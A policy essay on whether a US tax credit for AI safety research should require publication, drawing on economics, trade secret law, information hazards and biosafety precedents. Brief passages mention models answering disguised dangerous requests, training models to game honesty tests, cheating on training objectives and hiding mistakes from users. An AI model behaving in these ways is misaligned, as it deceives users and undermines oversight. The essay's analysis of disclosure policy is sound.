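Only the gap in citations is statistically significant. Hu finds a somewhat clearer pattern when comparing fields of technology, as the effect on the number of patents is significant in transparent fields but not in the others. But the difference between the two estimates (about 6% and 3%) is small relative to their margins of error.

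The margins of error in the state comparisons may also be too narrow, because Hu's method doesn't account for the likely similarity between a state's results from one year to the next. Hu acknowledges that economists have criticised the method of comparing places that adopt a policy at different times. A company's annual accounts also show how much it spends on research, but seldom what the research found. The dissertation is a reason to investigate whether openness makes credits more effective, but it is not strong enough evidence to justify a publication condition.

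### How much carries over to AI safety

In very different settings, people used research more when they could read it or work with it more easily. This supports the premise that publication increases the benefit to others. It is harder to say whether the increase is large enough, but the $10 million example gives a way to check.

In that example, other developers gain $1.8 million from the project if it stays secret, and publishing costs its developer $1.5 million. Publication is therefore good for society only if it raises the others' gain by more than $1.5 million, or 83%. The effects in these studies are much smaller. Free access to medical papers raised their citations in patents by 12% to 27%, and earlier publication raised citations to patents by about 15%. Undoing the 20% to 30% loss that Williams found for Celera's genes would be an increase of 25% to 43%. If publication raised the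 other developers' gain by 12% to 43%, they would get an extra $0.2 million to $0.8 million. That is less than the developer would lose, so society would be better off if the project stayed secret.

The dollar amounts here are invented, so this is not a forecast. The percentages also come from milder changes than going from secrecy to publication. The medical papers were already on sale, the patents were already public in Europe, and academics could already look at Celera's data. A safety finding that would otherwise never leave the company starts with much less access, so publishing it could easily more than double its use. For findings that would soon get out anyway, the low percentages are a better guide.

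Like the spillover estimates, these studies don't measure accidents avoided, and citations can miss the most valuable response to a safety finding. A developer that stops using a common training method after reading that it makes models deceive their users has no reason to file a patent or write a paper about the decision.

In the mouse study, scientists could read about DuPont's mice for years, but research expanded when they could work with the animals. Much AI safety research is about particular models, which outsiders often can't inspect or alter. If a developer publishes a paper on a flaw inside a model that outsiders can't examine, other researchers may be unable to confirm the result or build on it. Requiring only a paper for the tax credit might therefore lead to less new research than the results for mice and genes suggest.

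## Trade secrets and the developer's decision to claim

Most of the inventors and scientists in those studies had little choice about disclosure, but a developer that dislikes the publication condition can choose not to claim the tax credit. Its decision depends on how much it would lose by publishing. When the findings are trade secrets, that loss can be large, and it is irreversible.

### How publication ends a trade secret

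Almost any technical information can be a trade secret under the United States Code's *Sec. 1839* (2021), including methods, processes and computer code. The owner must take reasonable steps to keep the information secret. It must also have economic value because people who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by lawful means. An unpublished way of training a model to refuse dangerous requests would usually qualify if the developer limited who could see it. The information doesn't have to be on paper, since the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, allows for trade secrets that an employee has memorised at work.

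Trade secret law, unlike patent law, allows rivals to use a method if they discover it independently or work it out by examining a product. A developer therefore loses little by publishing a method its rivals would find within months, but much more by publishing one that would have kept it ahead for years.

The US Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto*, a 1984 case about safety research, that an owner who reveals a trade secret to people with no duty to keep it confidential loses the property right in it. To sell pesticides, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency data on their effects on health and the environment, which the company had spent more than $23.6 million producing. Monsanto sued over a law that let the agency show much of the data to the public and use it when judging competitors' applications. The Court found it irrelevant that Monsanto could still use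 the data to develop products, because the right was valuable only as long as competitors lacked the data.

Monsanto also argued that the government was taking its property without paying for it, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. The Court rejected this argument for data submitted after the disclosure rules took effect in 1978. A company that knows the terms and submits data in return for an economic advantage can hardly call that a taking, provided the terms are rationally related to a legitimate government interest. A publication condition on a tax credit looks easier to defend, since a developer can sell AI systems without the credit but Monsanto could not sell a pesticide without registering it.

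Monsanto had a stronger claim over data it submitted from October 1972 to September 1978, when the law guaranteed confidentiality for designated trade secrets. If the agency disclosed those secrets, the government might have to compensate the company. Congress could therefore require future claimants to publish, but it might have to compensate developers if it promised them confidentiality and later released their filings.

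### How much different safety findings give away

Some safety findings would help a rival much more than others. No one has measured how much developers lose by publishing them, so any ranking of those losses is a judgment about what a competitor could do with each kind of result.

Publishing an interpretability method usually gives away little, because a rival could use it to study its own models but would not learn how the developer had built or trained the original one. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, consider this kind of work relatively unproblematic to publish. The developer can still lose something, however, and Arbel uses a breakthrough interpretability method as his example of a finding that competitors could adopt for free. He suggests letting the inventor patent the method but requiring them to license it on fair terms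 for modest royalties.

A safety-training recipe is likely to be much more valuable to rivals, because the data, training steps and settings that a developer uses to make a model behave well often make it a better product too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known example, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers first developed the technique for safety, as Delaney and colleagues point out, but it also makes a model more helpful.

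A classifier is a separate model that screens requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. A developer would lose little by explaining the general idea. Publishing the detailed design, including the training examples and the threshold for blocking an answer, would save a rival months of work and could also help people get past the classifier. How much a developer loses by publishing therefore depends on how much detail the tax credit requires.

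Publishing the results of an evaluation of an unreleased model could show competitors what the model can do and how soon it might reach the market. Much of that information loses its commercial value once customers can use the model, so a short delay in publishing the results might prevent most of the developer's loss. The test itself may be harmless to publish from the start.

### What developers publish and withhold

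Delaney and colleagues found 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted each into the category it fitted best.

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to attacks and unusual inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
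| Honesty | 3 |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from models | 2 |
| Deliberately flawed models built for study | 1 |
| Safety among several interacting AI systems | 0 |
| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 |

The largest category, human feedback, is also one of the most commercially useful, so commercial value did not stop companies from publishing in those years. But a count of published papers can't show what share of the work they kept secret. The companies may have published 31 papers on human feedback because they did far more research on it than on anything else. A paper can also describe a method in general terms and leave out the details that make it work well in a product.

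The survey lists several reasons for withholding safety research. Competitors could use it to make their own systems more capable, foreign governments could use it too, and researchers may not want to spend the time writing a paper. A tax credit could be particularly effective in the last case, because the developer has nothing to hide and needs only enough money to cover the cost of writing.

Since then, Google DeepMind has become more guarded. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, according to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Google researchers published their papers on the transformer, the design behind most modern language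 models, in 2017, but one DeepMind researcher could not imagine the company releasing them now.

DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). Its publication list includes MONA, a safety-training method from January 2025 meant to stop models from learning multi-step ways to cheat on their training objective. One paper from before the newspaper's report can't show how the embargo affected safety research, but it shows that the company was still willing to publish some training methods.

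Companies may also withhold results that would embarrass them. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times that the company had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models, as well as work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

WIRED reported a similar problem at OpenAI in December 2025. Four people told the magazine that the company had become hesitant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two people leaving. OpenAI said it had only expanded the economic team's scope, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. Tom Cunningham, one of those who left, wrote in a farewell message that the team risked becoming a "de facto advocacy arm", according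 to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

This was economic research, so it is only indirect evidence about safety findings. But a paper on a dangerous flaw in a company's own model could be at least as embarrassing. The company might lose customers or attract regulators' attention even if rivals learned nothing they could use. When deciding whether to claim the credit, a developer would weigh that risk along with what it would lose by disclosing its research. The public, however, has a strong interest in reading such a paper.

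### Why companies publish, and why they stop

Companies have long published research without a tax credit requiring it. Publishing helps them recruit scientists, who want other scientists to know their work, and it can impress investors, customers and regulators. Doing their own research also helps companies understand what universities discover. Delaney and colleagues expect a good safety reputation to help AI companies attract staff and customers.

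Developers may also publish their safety research to set standards. Arbel argues that good safety practices can become the standard of "reasonable care" that courts apply in negligence cases. A developer whose published method became that standard would already meet it, while its rivals would have to catch up.

DeepMind's recent experience is weak evidence that recruitment matters. Its share of new researchers and advanced engineers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa dropped from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26, according to figures from the firm Zeki Data, reported by Nolan. Zeki's researchers think the tighter publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive. But rivals were also offering more cash and valuable stock, and some staff disliked the shift from open-ended science to products. About 14% of those who left DeepMind in the past year went to OpenAI, which also faces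 complaints about limits on publishing.

*Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) provides the best evidence on why companies stop. It covers 800,000 papers that American listed companies published between 1980 and 2015. It treats citations to a company's papers in its own patents as a sign that the company was using its science, and citations in rivals' patents as a sign that the science was helping competitors. Rivals that sold similar products were given more weight.

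Companies published more research when they used it themselves and less when rivals used it. In a working-paper version of their study, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020) estimate that a 10% increase in citations to a company's papers from rivals' patents was associated with about 0.8% fewer papers two years later. The figure rose to about 1.5% when they used differences in research tax credits to isolate changes in rivals' patenting. Roughly two extra citations from a company's own patents offset three from rivals' patents.

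A company's market value also tended to be lower when rivals used its science. If companies published mainly to build a reputation, citations from rivals should have raised their value by confirming that the research was good. On average, the benefit to competitors seems to have outweighed any gain in reputation.

The pressure also grew over time. In 1990, a company's patents were as likely to cite its own research as a rival's, but by 2015 they were twice as likely to cite a rival's, according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021). Over that period, the number of papers relative to sales fell by about 60%. Arora and colleagues calculate that rivals' growing use of the research could account for about half of the decline, though they don't claim their estimates show cause and effect.

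The companies were manufacturers, and AI developers may respond differently. A company that publishes fewer papers may also be doing the same research and keeping more of it secret, rather than doing less research, which is how Arora and colleagues interpret the decline. A publication condition could get the withheld results published if the company is only keeping more secret, but it could reduce research further if rivals' use of the company's findings is what discourages it.

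### When a developer will claim

For research that a developer would do anyway, the decision is simple. It claims the credit only if

credit > disclosure loss + compliance cost.

Compliance cost includes writing up the results, keeping records and dealing with the tax authority. Any reputation the developer gains by publishing reduces the disclosure loss and may cancel it.

Suppose a developer has three safety projects that cost $10 million each. A 25% credit is worth $2.5 million per project if the developer publishes the results. The example ignores compliance costs. The disclosure losses are invented, but they follow the ranking above.

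| $ millions | Interpretability method | Classifier design | Training recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Disclosure loss | 0.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Gain from claiming | 2.5 | 0.5 | −5.5 |
| Net subsidy as a share of cost | 25% | 5% | None |
| **Does the developer claim?** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

The developer gets the full benefit of the credit for the interpretability method, which it might have published anyway. If so, the $2.5 million is a windfall. But the developer might not have written the paper, or even started the project, without the credit. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues saw little incentive for companies to do much more work on interacting AI systems or on systems that are safe by design. A credit for neglected subjects like these could pay for new research even if the developer lost nothing by publishing it.

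For the classifier, the developer gives up a secret worth $2 million to get a $2.5 million credit, so the 25% credit is worth only 5% on net. A compliance cost of more than $0.5 million would deter it from claiming. So would a risk of more than one in five that the IRS would reject the claim after the paper came out, because the developer would have to repay the credit when the secret was already public.

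The developer might also do better with the ordinary research credit, which doesn't require publication. At its average rate of 8.2%, that credit is worth about $0.8 million on a $10 million project. If Congress let developers claim only one of the two credits for the same spending, this developer would take the ordinary one and keep the classifier secret.

The training recipe stays secret at any credit rate below 80%. If the developer would have published the interpretability method anyway, the government spends $5 million on the two credits and gets only one additional paper, on the classifier.

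A large enough reward can overcome a strong preference for secrecy. Monsanto continued to submit data after the 1978 law allowed more disclosure, and the Supreme Court took this as a sign that the company accepted the bargain. But the reward was permission to sell its products in the United States, which is worth far more to a company than a quarter of its research costs.

A publication condition therefore tends to bring out the results that are worth least to rivals. Academics, regulators and hospitals that use AI may still learn a great deal from them. An interpretability method, for example, could be useful to these readers even if no competitor could turn it into a better product. But developers would be just as willing to publish findings that are useful to no one. The condition can also leave valuable results unpublished, such as the training recipe. If publishing it would bring other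 developers and the public $12 million of benefits, society would gain $4 million after subtracting the developer's loss, but the developer would still refuse.

### Whether the developer can pay for its own secret

A supporter of the condition could reply that the training recipe doesn't need a subsidy. If keeping it secret is worth $8 million, the developer already has a good reason to do the research. Taxpayers shouldn't pay for knowledge that a company keeps to itself, and the condition saves their money for findings that other people can use.

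This is a good reply when the developer would do the research without the credit. It is weaker for a project that mainly protects the public from harm, because the public is protected even if no one reads the results, and the developer can't charge for that protection.

Suppose a $10 million project makes a model less likely to cause accidents and spares the public $15 million of harm. The project is worth $8 million to the developer in secret, because a more reliable model attracts customers, and $5 million if it publishes. The developer has four options:

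| $ millions | Value to developer | Credit | Cost | Developer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, no credit | 8.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | −2.0 |
| Secret, 25% credit without the condition | 8.0 | 2.5 | 10.0 | +0.5 |
| Published, 25% credit with the condition | 5.0 | 2.5 | 10.0 | −2.5 |
| No project | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The developer does the project only if it can claim the credit and keep the results secret. If the credit requires publication, the developer does not do the project, and the public suffers $15 million of harm that a $2.5 million credit without the requirement would have prevented. Any disclosure loss above $0.5 million would have the same effect. The developer would do the research and publish it only if the credit rate were more than 50%. That might be worth paying if other developers would learn enough from the results, but it would cost the government at least twice as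 much.

If the secret were worth $11 million to the developer, the reply would be right, because the developer would do the project without a credit and a subsidy without the publication condition would be a windfall. The reply fails when the secret is worth enough to make publication costly but less than the research costs.

A large AI company could easily afford to lose $2 million on a safety project but may still prefer to spend the money on something more profitable. According to Arbel, OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of its computing power but gave it only 1% to 2%.

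It is harder to know which projects really spare the public $15 million of harm. A developer that wants a credit for secret research has a strong reason to exaggerate its benefits. In Monsanto's case, the trial court thought the public could rely on the EPA's approval of a pesticide and didn't need to see the data. The Supreme Court answered that public disclosure can be an effective check on the agency's decisions. A government body could read a developer's results in confidence and test its claims without ending the trade secret, but the public would have to trust that body's judgment.

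## Safety findings that could do harm if published

Publishing a safety finding may reduce a developer's profit, but it may also harm people outside the company. The developer has little reason to consider that harm when it decides whether to claim a tax credit.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. Publishing safety research can create this risk in several ways.

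A paper can describe a weakness that attackers can use. Suppose a developer finds that its model refuses a dangerous request made in plain language but answers when the user disguises it. Engineers need the details to repair the model, but people who want the dangerous answer can use the same details to get it.

A safety method can also make models more capable. A developer might train a model to check its own work so that it misleads users less often. The same training could help the model finish long, difficult tasks, including breaking into computer networks. Rivals that adopted the method could build more powerful systems sooner.

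Publishing a test can make it unreliable. Suppose researchers write a set of situations that reveal whether a model lies when lying would help it. Once the test is public, developers can train their models to pass it. They may even do so by accident, if their training data includes web pages that contain the questions. The model would then score well without being any more honest.

Bostrom also sorts these hazards by what has to spread to cause harm. According to the forum post *types of information hazards*, which summarises his list, a data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, while an idea hazard needs only the general idea. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information that is already public. Deleting the details from a paper deals with the data hazard but leaves the other two. For example, a review of known attacks on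 AI models might contain nothing new but still give an attacker a useful list.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that determine whether publishing a finding helps attackers or defenders more.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have discovered the finding themselves or heard of it from each other anyway, and on whether they can use it. Some attackers don't read research papers, and others lack the money or skill to act on them. Publication therefore most helps people who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it. Publishing code helps the less skilled among them, and publishing a trained model helps those who can't afford to train their own. Even a paper about defence can help attackers, who may learn how to avoid a detection system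 from its design.

The same two questions apply to defenders, and Shevlane and Dafoe add three more: how many extra people will work on a solution after reading the paper, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. All of these answers matter more when an attack could do more harm.

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish should ask what they would want the whole field to do. They reject the argument some researchers make that publishing is harmless because another group will soon publish the same thing. Congress should ask the same question, since a tax rule would influence every developer at once.

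The table gives answers to these questions for an ordinary software flaw and for a weakness that all current AI models share and no one knows how to remove. The answers for the software flaw mostly follow Shevlane and Dafoe.

| Question | Software flaw with a patch | Weakness shared by all models |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Often, since flaws are common and fairly easy to find | Some would, by experimenting with public models |
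| Can attackers use the paper? | Yes, until users install the patch | Yes, against every model, for as long as the weakness lasts |
| Would defenders find it anyway? | The software's maker may not know of it | Large developers might, but their customers probably wouldn't |
| Would more people work on a solution? | The maker can usually write a patch alone | Yes, and this could be the main benefit |
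| Is there a solution? | Yes, often within weeks | Not yet, though customers can avoid risky uses |
| How hard is it to spread? | Easy, through automatic updates | Hard, since each developer must change its models and old copies remain in use |

The usual practice in computer security works well for the software flaw. The researcher warns the maker, waits for a patch and then publishes. Waiting does not work for the shared weakness, because a patch may never come.

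Locksmiths faced a similar problem in 2003, when a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole master-key system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

Still, it can be worth publicising a weakness that can't be fixed. A hospital that knew about it might decide not to let an AI model read patients' records. A warning needs much less detail than an attack, so publishing only the warning may give the public most of the benefit without most of the danger.

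Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which can't be patched like software. For example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and people can't easily stop trusting familiar voices.

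This conclusion fits research on fake text and speech better than it fits safety research. Many safety findings concern flaws in a model itself, and a developer that runs the model on its own servers can change it for every user at once. Shevlane and Dafoe also leave out the benefits of publishing that are unrelated to security, such as scientific progress, which could make a paper worth publishing even if it slightly increases misuse.

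### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible text, but withheld the larger versions. It feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake product reviews, comments and news. The company planned to release the model in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term it borrowed from computer security.

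Some researchers used arguments from computer security to criticise OpenAI's decision to delay releasing the full version of GPT-2. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that a malicious group could build one too. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that computer security researchers often delay publication by only about a month, while OpenAI was waiting several months.

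Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised the delay, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published a model, he accepted that there were dangers but argued that the dangers made openness more important, because researchers needed the tools to guard against misuse.

A team at the University of Washington acted on similar reasoning with Grover, a model designed to write fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it. The team published the code at once and released the largest version of the model several months later. But when the team used a detector to remove the articles it recognised as fake, the remaining fakes were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many new examples. A forger with access to a public detector could filter articles in the same way.

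OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019 and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That does not prove the delay was unnecessary, because fake reviews are hard to trace to a particular model and the delay itself may have prevented some misuse. The students' version suggests that the delay did little to stop skilled people, though it may have done more to stop people who could run a finished model but not build one.

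Zhang and colleagues surveyed more than 500 AI researchers in 2019, and most thought that institutions working on machine learning should review research for possible harms before publication. The survey predates ChatGPT and today's much more powerful models, so it is a poor guide to current opinion. Researchers who support review in principle may also be less willing to accept a reviewer's decision about their own paper.

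### The bird flu papers

Biologists had a fiercer dispute in 2011 and 2012, over research on the H5N1 bird flu virus. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered it to spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies.

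Fouchier announced his result at a conference before publishing it. He described the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. He had submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka had submitted his to *Nature*.

US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review the papers, although it had no legal power to stop publication. In December 2011, the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains that the board wanted the journals to omit the information others would need to repeat the experiments. The board's main reason was that the benefits to science and public health did not justify the risk of someone making a weapon.

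The board still wanted people to know that H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals, because health officials had been unsure whether it could. In Bostrom's terms, the board wanted to publish the idea but withhold the dangerous data.

In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days. The pause lasted about a year, according to Epstein (2025) in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. At a February meeting at the World Health Organization in Geneva, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The US government then asked the board to look at revised versions of the papers.

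The board reversed its position in March. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. The majority concluded that the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. It also thought that knowing the mutations might help officials recognise a dangerous strain in birds or people, and that secrecy could damage international cooperation against flu.

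The six dissenters saw the same evidence but thought that Fouchier's virus spread through the air and appeared to be as harmful as the original, so his paper could help someone misuse the research in the near term. They also doubted that the paper would be of much immediate use to health officials, because natural viruses might evolve in other ways and existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus before it had spread.

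The reversal also had a practical reason. Ken Berns, a member of the board, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that redaction could not work because there was no good international system for passing the missing details to the people who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's later that year.

The board had access to the full papers, the authors, outside experts and a classified briefing. Even so, it changed its mind within four months, and a third of its members still disagreed about what a reader could do with one of the papers. A tax examiner deciding whether an AI finding was too dangerous to publish would have far less help.

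### What the United States now requires in biology

After the dispute, US policy shifted from judging finished papers towards judging research before it begins. The board had recommended this because the options are poor once a dangerous result exists.

A policy of March 2012 required federal agencies to give special scrutiny to research with any of 15 pathogens and toxins if it might produce one of seven dangerous effects. In 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services added stricter criteria for funding experiments that made H5N1 more transmissible. These included that it expected the researchers to share the results broadly and that they could manage the risk of misuse. Of these rules, this comes closest to a publication condition, but officials applied it to individual proposals before funding them, whereas a company usually claims a research tax credit after it has done the work.

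In May 2025, Executive Order 14292 suspended federally funded work that might be "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful in specified ways. NIH issued instructions to researchers that month and in June (NIH, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reports in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that agencies halted 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis.

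The United States Government (2026) replaced its earlier policies with one dated 20 July 2026. The new policy bans federal funding for research that could have serious consequences for society and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes. These include making a biological agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. Wain-Hobson points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that the ban covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. An independent body must review research that might fall within the ban before an agency can fund it.

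The new policy applies to all biological agents, not just the 15 listed in 2012. It covers purely computational work only if the work involves a country, institution or person that the government considers a concern. Companies and universities that receive no federal money for life sciences are only encouraged to follow it. The White House has said it will look into rules for privately funded research.

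The policy contains little about publication. If a journal asks, authors must describe the precautions they took and any limits on information that were a condition of their funding. Journals can decide whether to give risky papers extra review. But the policy's definition of serious consequences explicitly includes information hazards, so when an agency decides whether to fund an experiment, it can consider the danger of what people would learn from the results.

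Agencies have until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance, and the 2025 suspension continues until they issue it and set up the new reviews. Critics think the terms are too vague. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, said the policy could prove too lax or too strict, according to an article that 虎嗅网 republished. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies define objective criteria for what counts as dangerous. AI safety has no comparable list of forbidden results, so a hazard exemption in a tax law would probably be even vaguer.

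### The case for openness

Flaws can persist when developers keep them secret. A developer may repair its own model without telling its rivals, who go on selling models with the same flaw. A developer may also put off an expensive repair if no customer knows to ask for one. The legal scholar Peter Swire, whose work Shevlane and Dafoe discuss, argues that openness about software code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret and programmers fix the ones they know about.

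Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking a developer's claims. If a company announces that its model passed a test for dangerous abilities but withholds the method, other researchers can't tell whether the test was too easy. Shevlane and Dafoe, who favour more caution than many AI researchers do, still count this as a drawback. Openness lets the public see what AI companies are working on and hold them responsible for it.

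Developers could also use a hazard exemption to hide embarrassing results. A paper showing that a popular model often deceives its users would hurt sales, and the developer could truthfully say that the paper might help someone make a model more deceptive. DeepMind reportedly held back work that showed Google's models performing poorly, even without a tax incentive to call such work hazardous.

These arguments are strongest for findings that help the public judge how safe a model is, and weaker for step-by-step attack instructions. A developer can report that an attack works, how often it works and on which models, without explaining how to carry it out. But other researchers would then have to take the result on trust or rediscover the method.

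### What a tax rule would reward

A simple example shows how much depends on the standard for redaction, which Americans for Responsible Innovation would leave to the implementing authorities.

Suppose a developer has completed two $10 million projects and can claim a 25% credit on each. In the first, the developer found a way to attack every current model. Publishing the attack would cost the developer $0.5 million and do the public $6 million more harm than good. The second project produced a harmless training recipe that would cost the developer $8 million to disclose, as in the earlier example.

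| $ millions | Attack method | Training recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Disclosure loss | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| Developer's gain if it publishes to get the credit | +2.0 | −5.5 |
| Developer's gain if it gets the credit by calling the result hazardous | +2.5 | +2.5 |

If the rule has no exemption, the developer earns $2 million by publishing the attack and keeps the recipe secret, but the public needs it to publish the recipe and keep the attack secret. A responsible developer might refuse to publish the attack, but it would then lose the credit. It might also avoid research on dangerous weaknesses in future and choose topics it could safely publish.

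A broad exemption solves that problem by letting the developer withhold the attack and still receive the credit. But the developer can also claim that publishing the recipe would be harmful, and collect $2.5 million for research it would have kept secret anyway. If it loses only the credit when the tax authority rejects the claim, it is no worse off for trying.

A developer may be able to claim truthfully that publishing a safety finding could do harm. A method that makes a model more reliable probably also makes it more capable, and greater capability can be dangerous. If that is enough to exempt a finding from publication, almost any good safety finding could qualify, and the publication condition would achieve very little.

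Under a narrow exemption, someone would have to judge each claim that a result is too dangerous to publish, and the bird flu dispute shows that experts can disagree even when they have all the evidence. The 2026 biology policy relies partly on researchers' own written statements about whether their work is dangerous. Because researchers who admit to danger may lose funding, the independent review body can check up to a quarter of the statements that report no danger each year. A false statement can cost a researcher or institution up to five years of federal life sciences funding. A hazard exemption in a tax credit would instead tempt developers to overstate danger, so auditors would need to concentrate on the claims that report it.

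## Bayh-Dole: what the United States asks of those who invent with federal money

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities, companies and other recipients of federal research money own the inventions they make with it. In return, they must report each invention to the agency that paid for the work, and the government keeps certain rights. The Act is an imperfect precedent for a publication condition because the public usually learns the details of an invention only if the owner applies for a patent.

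Before 1980, the government generally kept ownership of inventions made with federal money, according to *Technology Transfer* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Congress changed this in the hope that owners who could profit from their inventions would turn more of them into products.

### From invention to patent

The duties apply to what the Act calls a "subject invention". *Definitions*, on the government's online legal archive Govinfo, gives two tests. The recipient must have conceived the invention, or first made it work, while doing research under a federal contract, grant or cooperative agreement, and patent law must protect the invention or potentially do so. National Law Review's *Government-Funded Inventions and iEdison* points out that a company with an idea that predates its grant still owes the duties if it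 first gets the invention working under the grant.

The Act gives small businesses and nonprofits the right to keep their inventions, and an executive order extended similar terms to larger companies. Agencies write these terms into their funding agreements. The text in force in August 2026, in eCFR's *Standard patent rights clauses*, sets these deadlines:

| What the recipient must do | Deadline |
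|---|---|
| Report the invention to the agency | 2 months after the inventor reports it in writing to the recipient's patent staff |
| Choose whether to keep ownership (called "title") | 2 years after reporting it to the agency |
| File a first patent application | 1 year after choosing to keep title |
| Follow a provisional application with a full one | 10 months after the provisional application |
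| Apply for patents abroad | 10 months after the first application |
| Report on how it is using the invention | When the agency asks, at most once a year |

The invention report must contain enough technical detail to make clear how the invention works. A recipient that publishes, sells or publicly uses the invention has only one year from then to apply for a US patent, so some of the later deadlines may arrive sooner.

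A recipient that misses the deadline for reporting an invention, choosing whether to keep ownership of it, or filing for a patent can lose the invention to the agency. It can usually still use the invention without paying royalties, unless it failed to report the invention on time.

Suppose a developer uses a federal grant to invent a way of detecting when someone is using a model to plan a cyberattack, and the method is patentable, which is often uncertain for software. The developer could report the method two months after its researchers wrote it up, choose to keep title two years later, and apply for a patent a year after that. The patent office usually publishes an application 18 months after it is filed, so other developers might first read about the method four years and eight months after the researchers wrote it up, by which time it could be obsolete. Google DeepMind's reported embargo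 is shorter, at six months.

The wait could be even longer, because recipients can ask for more time to decide whether to keep title to an invention. Agencies approved 91% of these requests in fiscal years 2022 to 2024, according to GAO.

### What the public gets to see

Publishing an invention too early can destroy the right to patent it, so agencies have to protect the reports they receive, which can delay publication. Under eCFR's *Confidentiality of contractor submissions*, an agency must refuse freedom-of-information requests for details of an invention while the funding recipient can still file a first patent application, unless the details are already public. Agencies that publish technical reports on the research they fund must leave out a recipient's invention documents if the recipient warns that they describe an invention it may keep, or if publishing them could prevent a patent.

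Reports on how a recipient is using an invention have stronger protection. Govinfo's *Disposition of rights*, which contains the Act's main duties, requires agencies to treat these reports as confidential commercial information and sets no end date for this protection.

A patent makes the detection method public, but a rival must still buy a licence to use it, wait for the patent to expire or find another method. Bayh-Dole therefore spares recipients much of the loss from disclosure that a publication condition would impose on a developer without a patent.

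The Bayh-Dole Act leaves recipients of federal money free to publish their findings but does not require them to. Separate rules require many grant recipients to release papers or data.

Suppose the grant also pays for an evaluation that finds a popular model hides its mistakes from users in 4% of tests. No one can patent that finding, so it is not a subject invention, and the Act doesn't require the developer to report it. But customers and regulators might learn more from it than from the detection method.

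### The rights the government keeps

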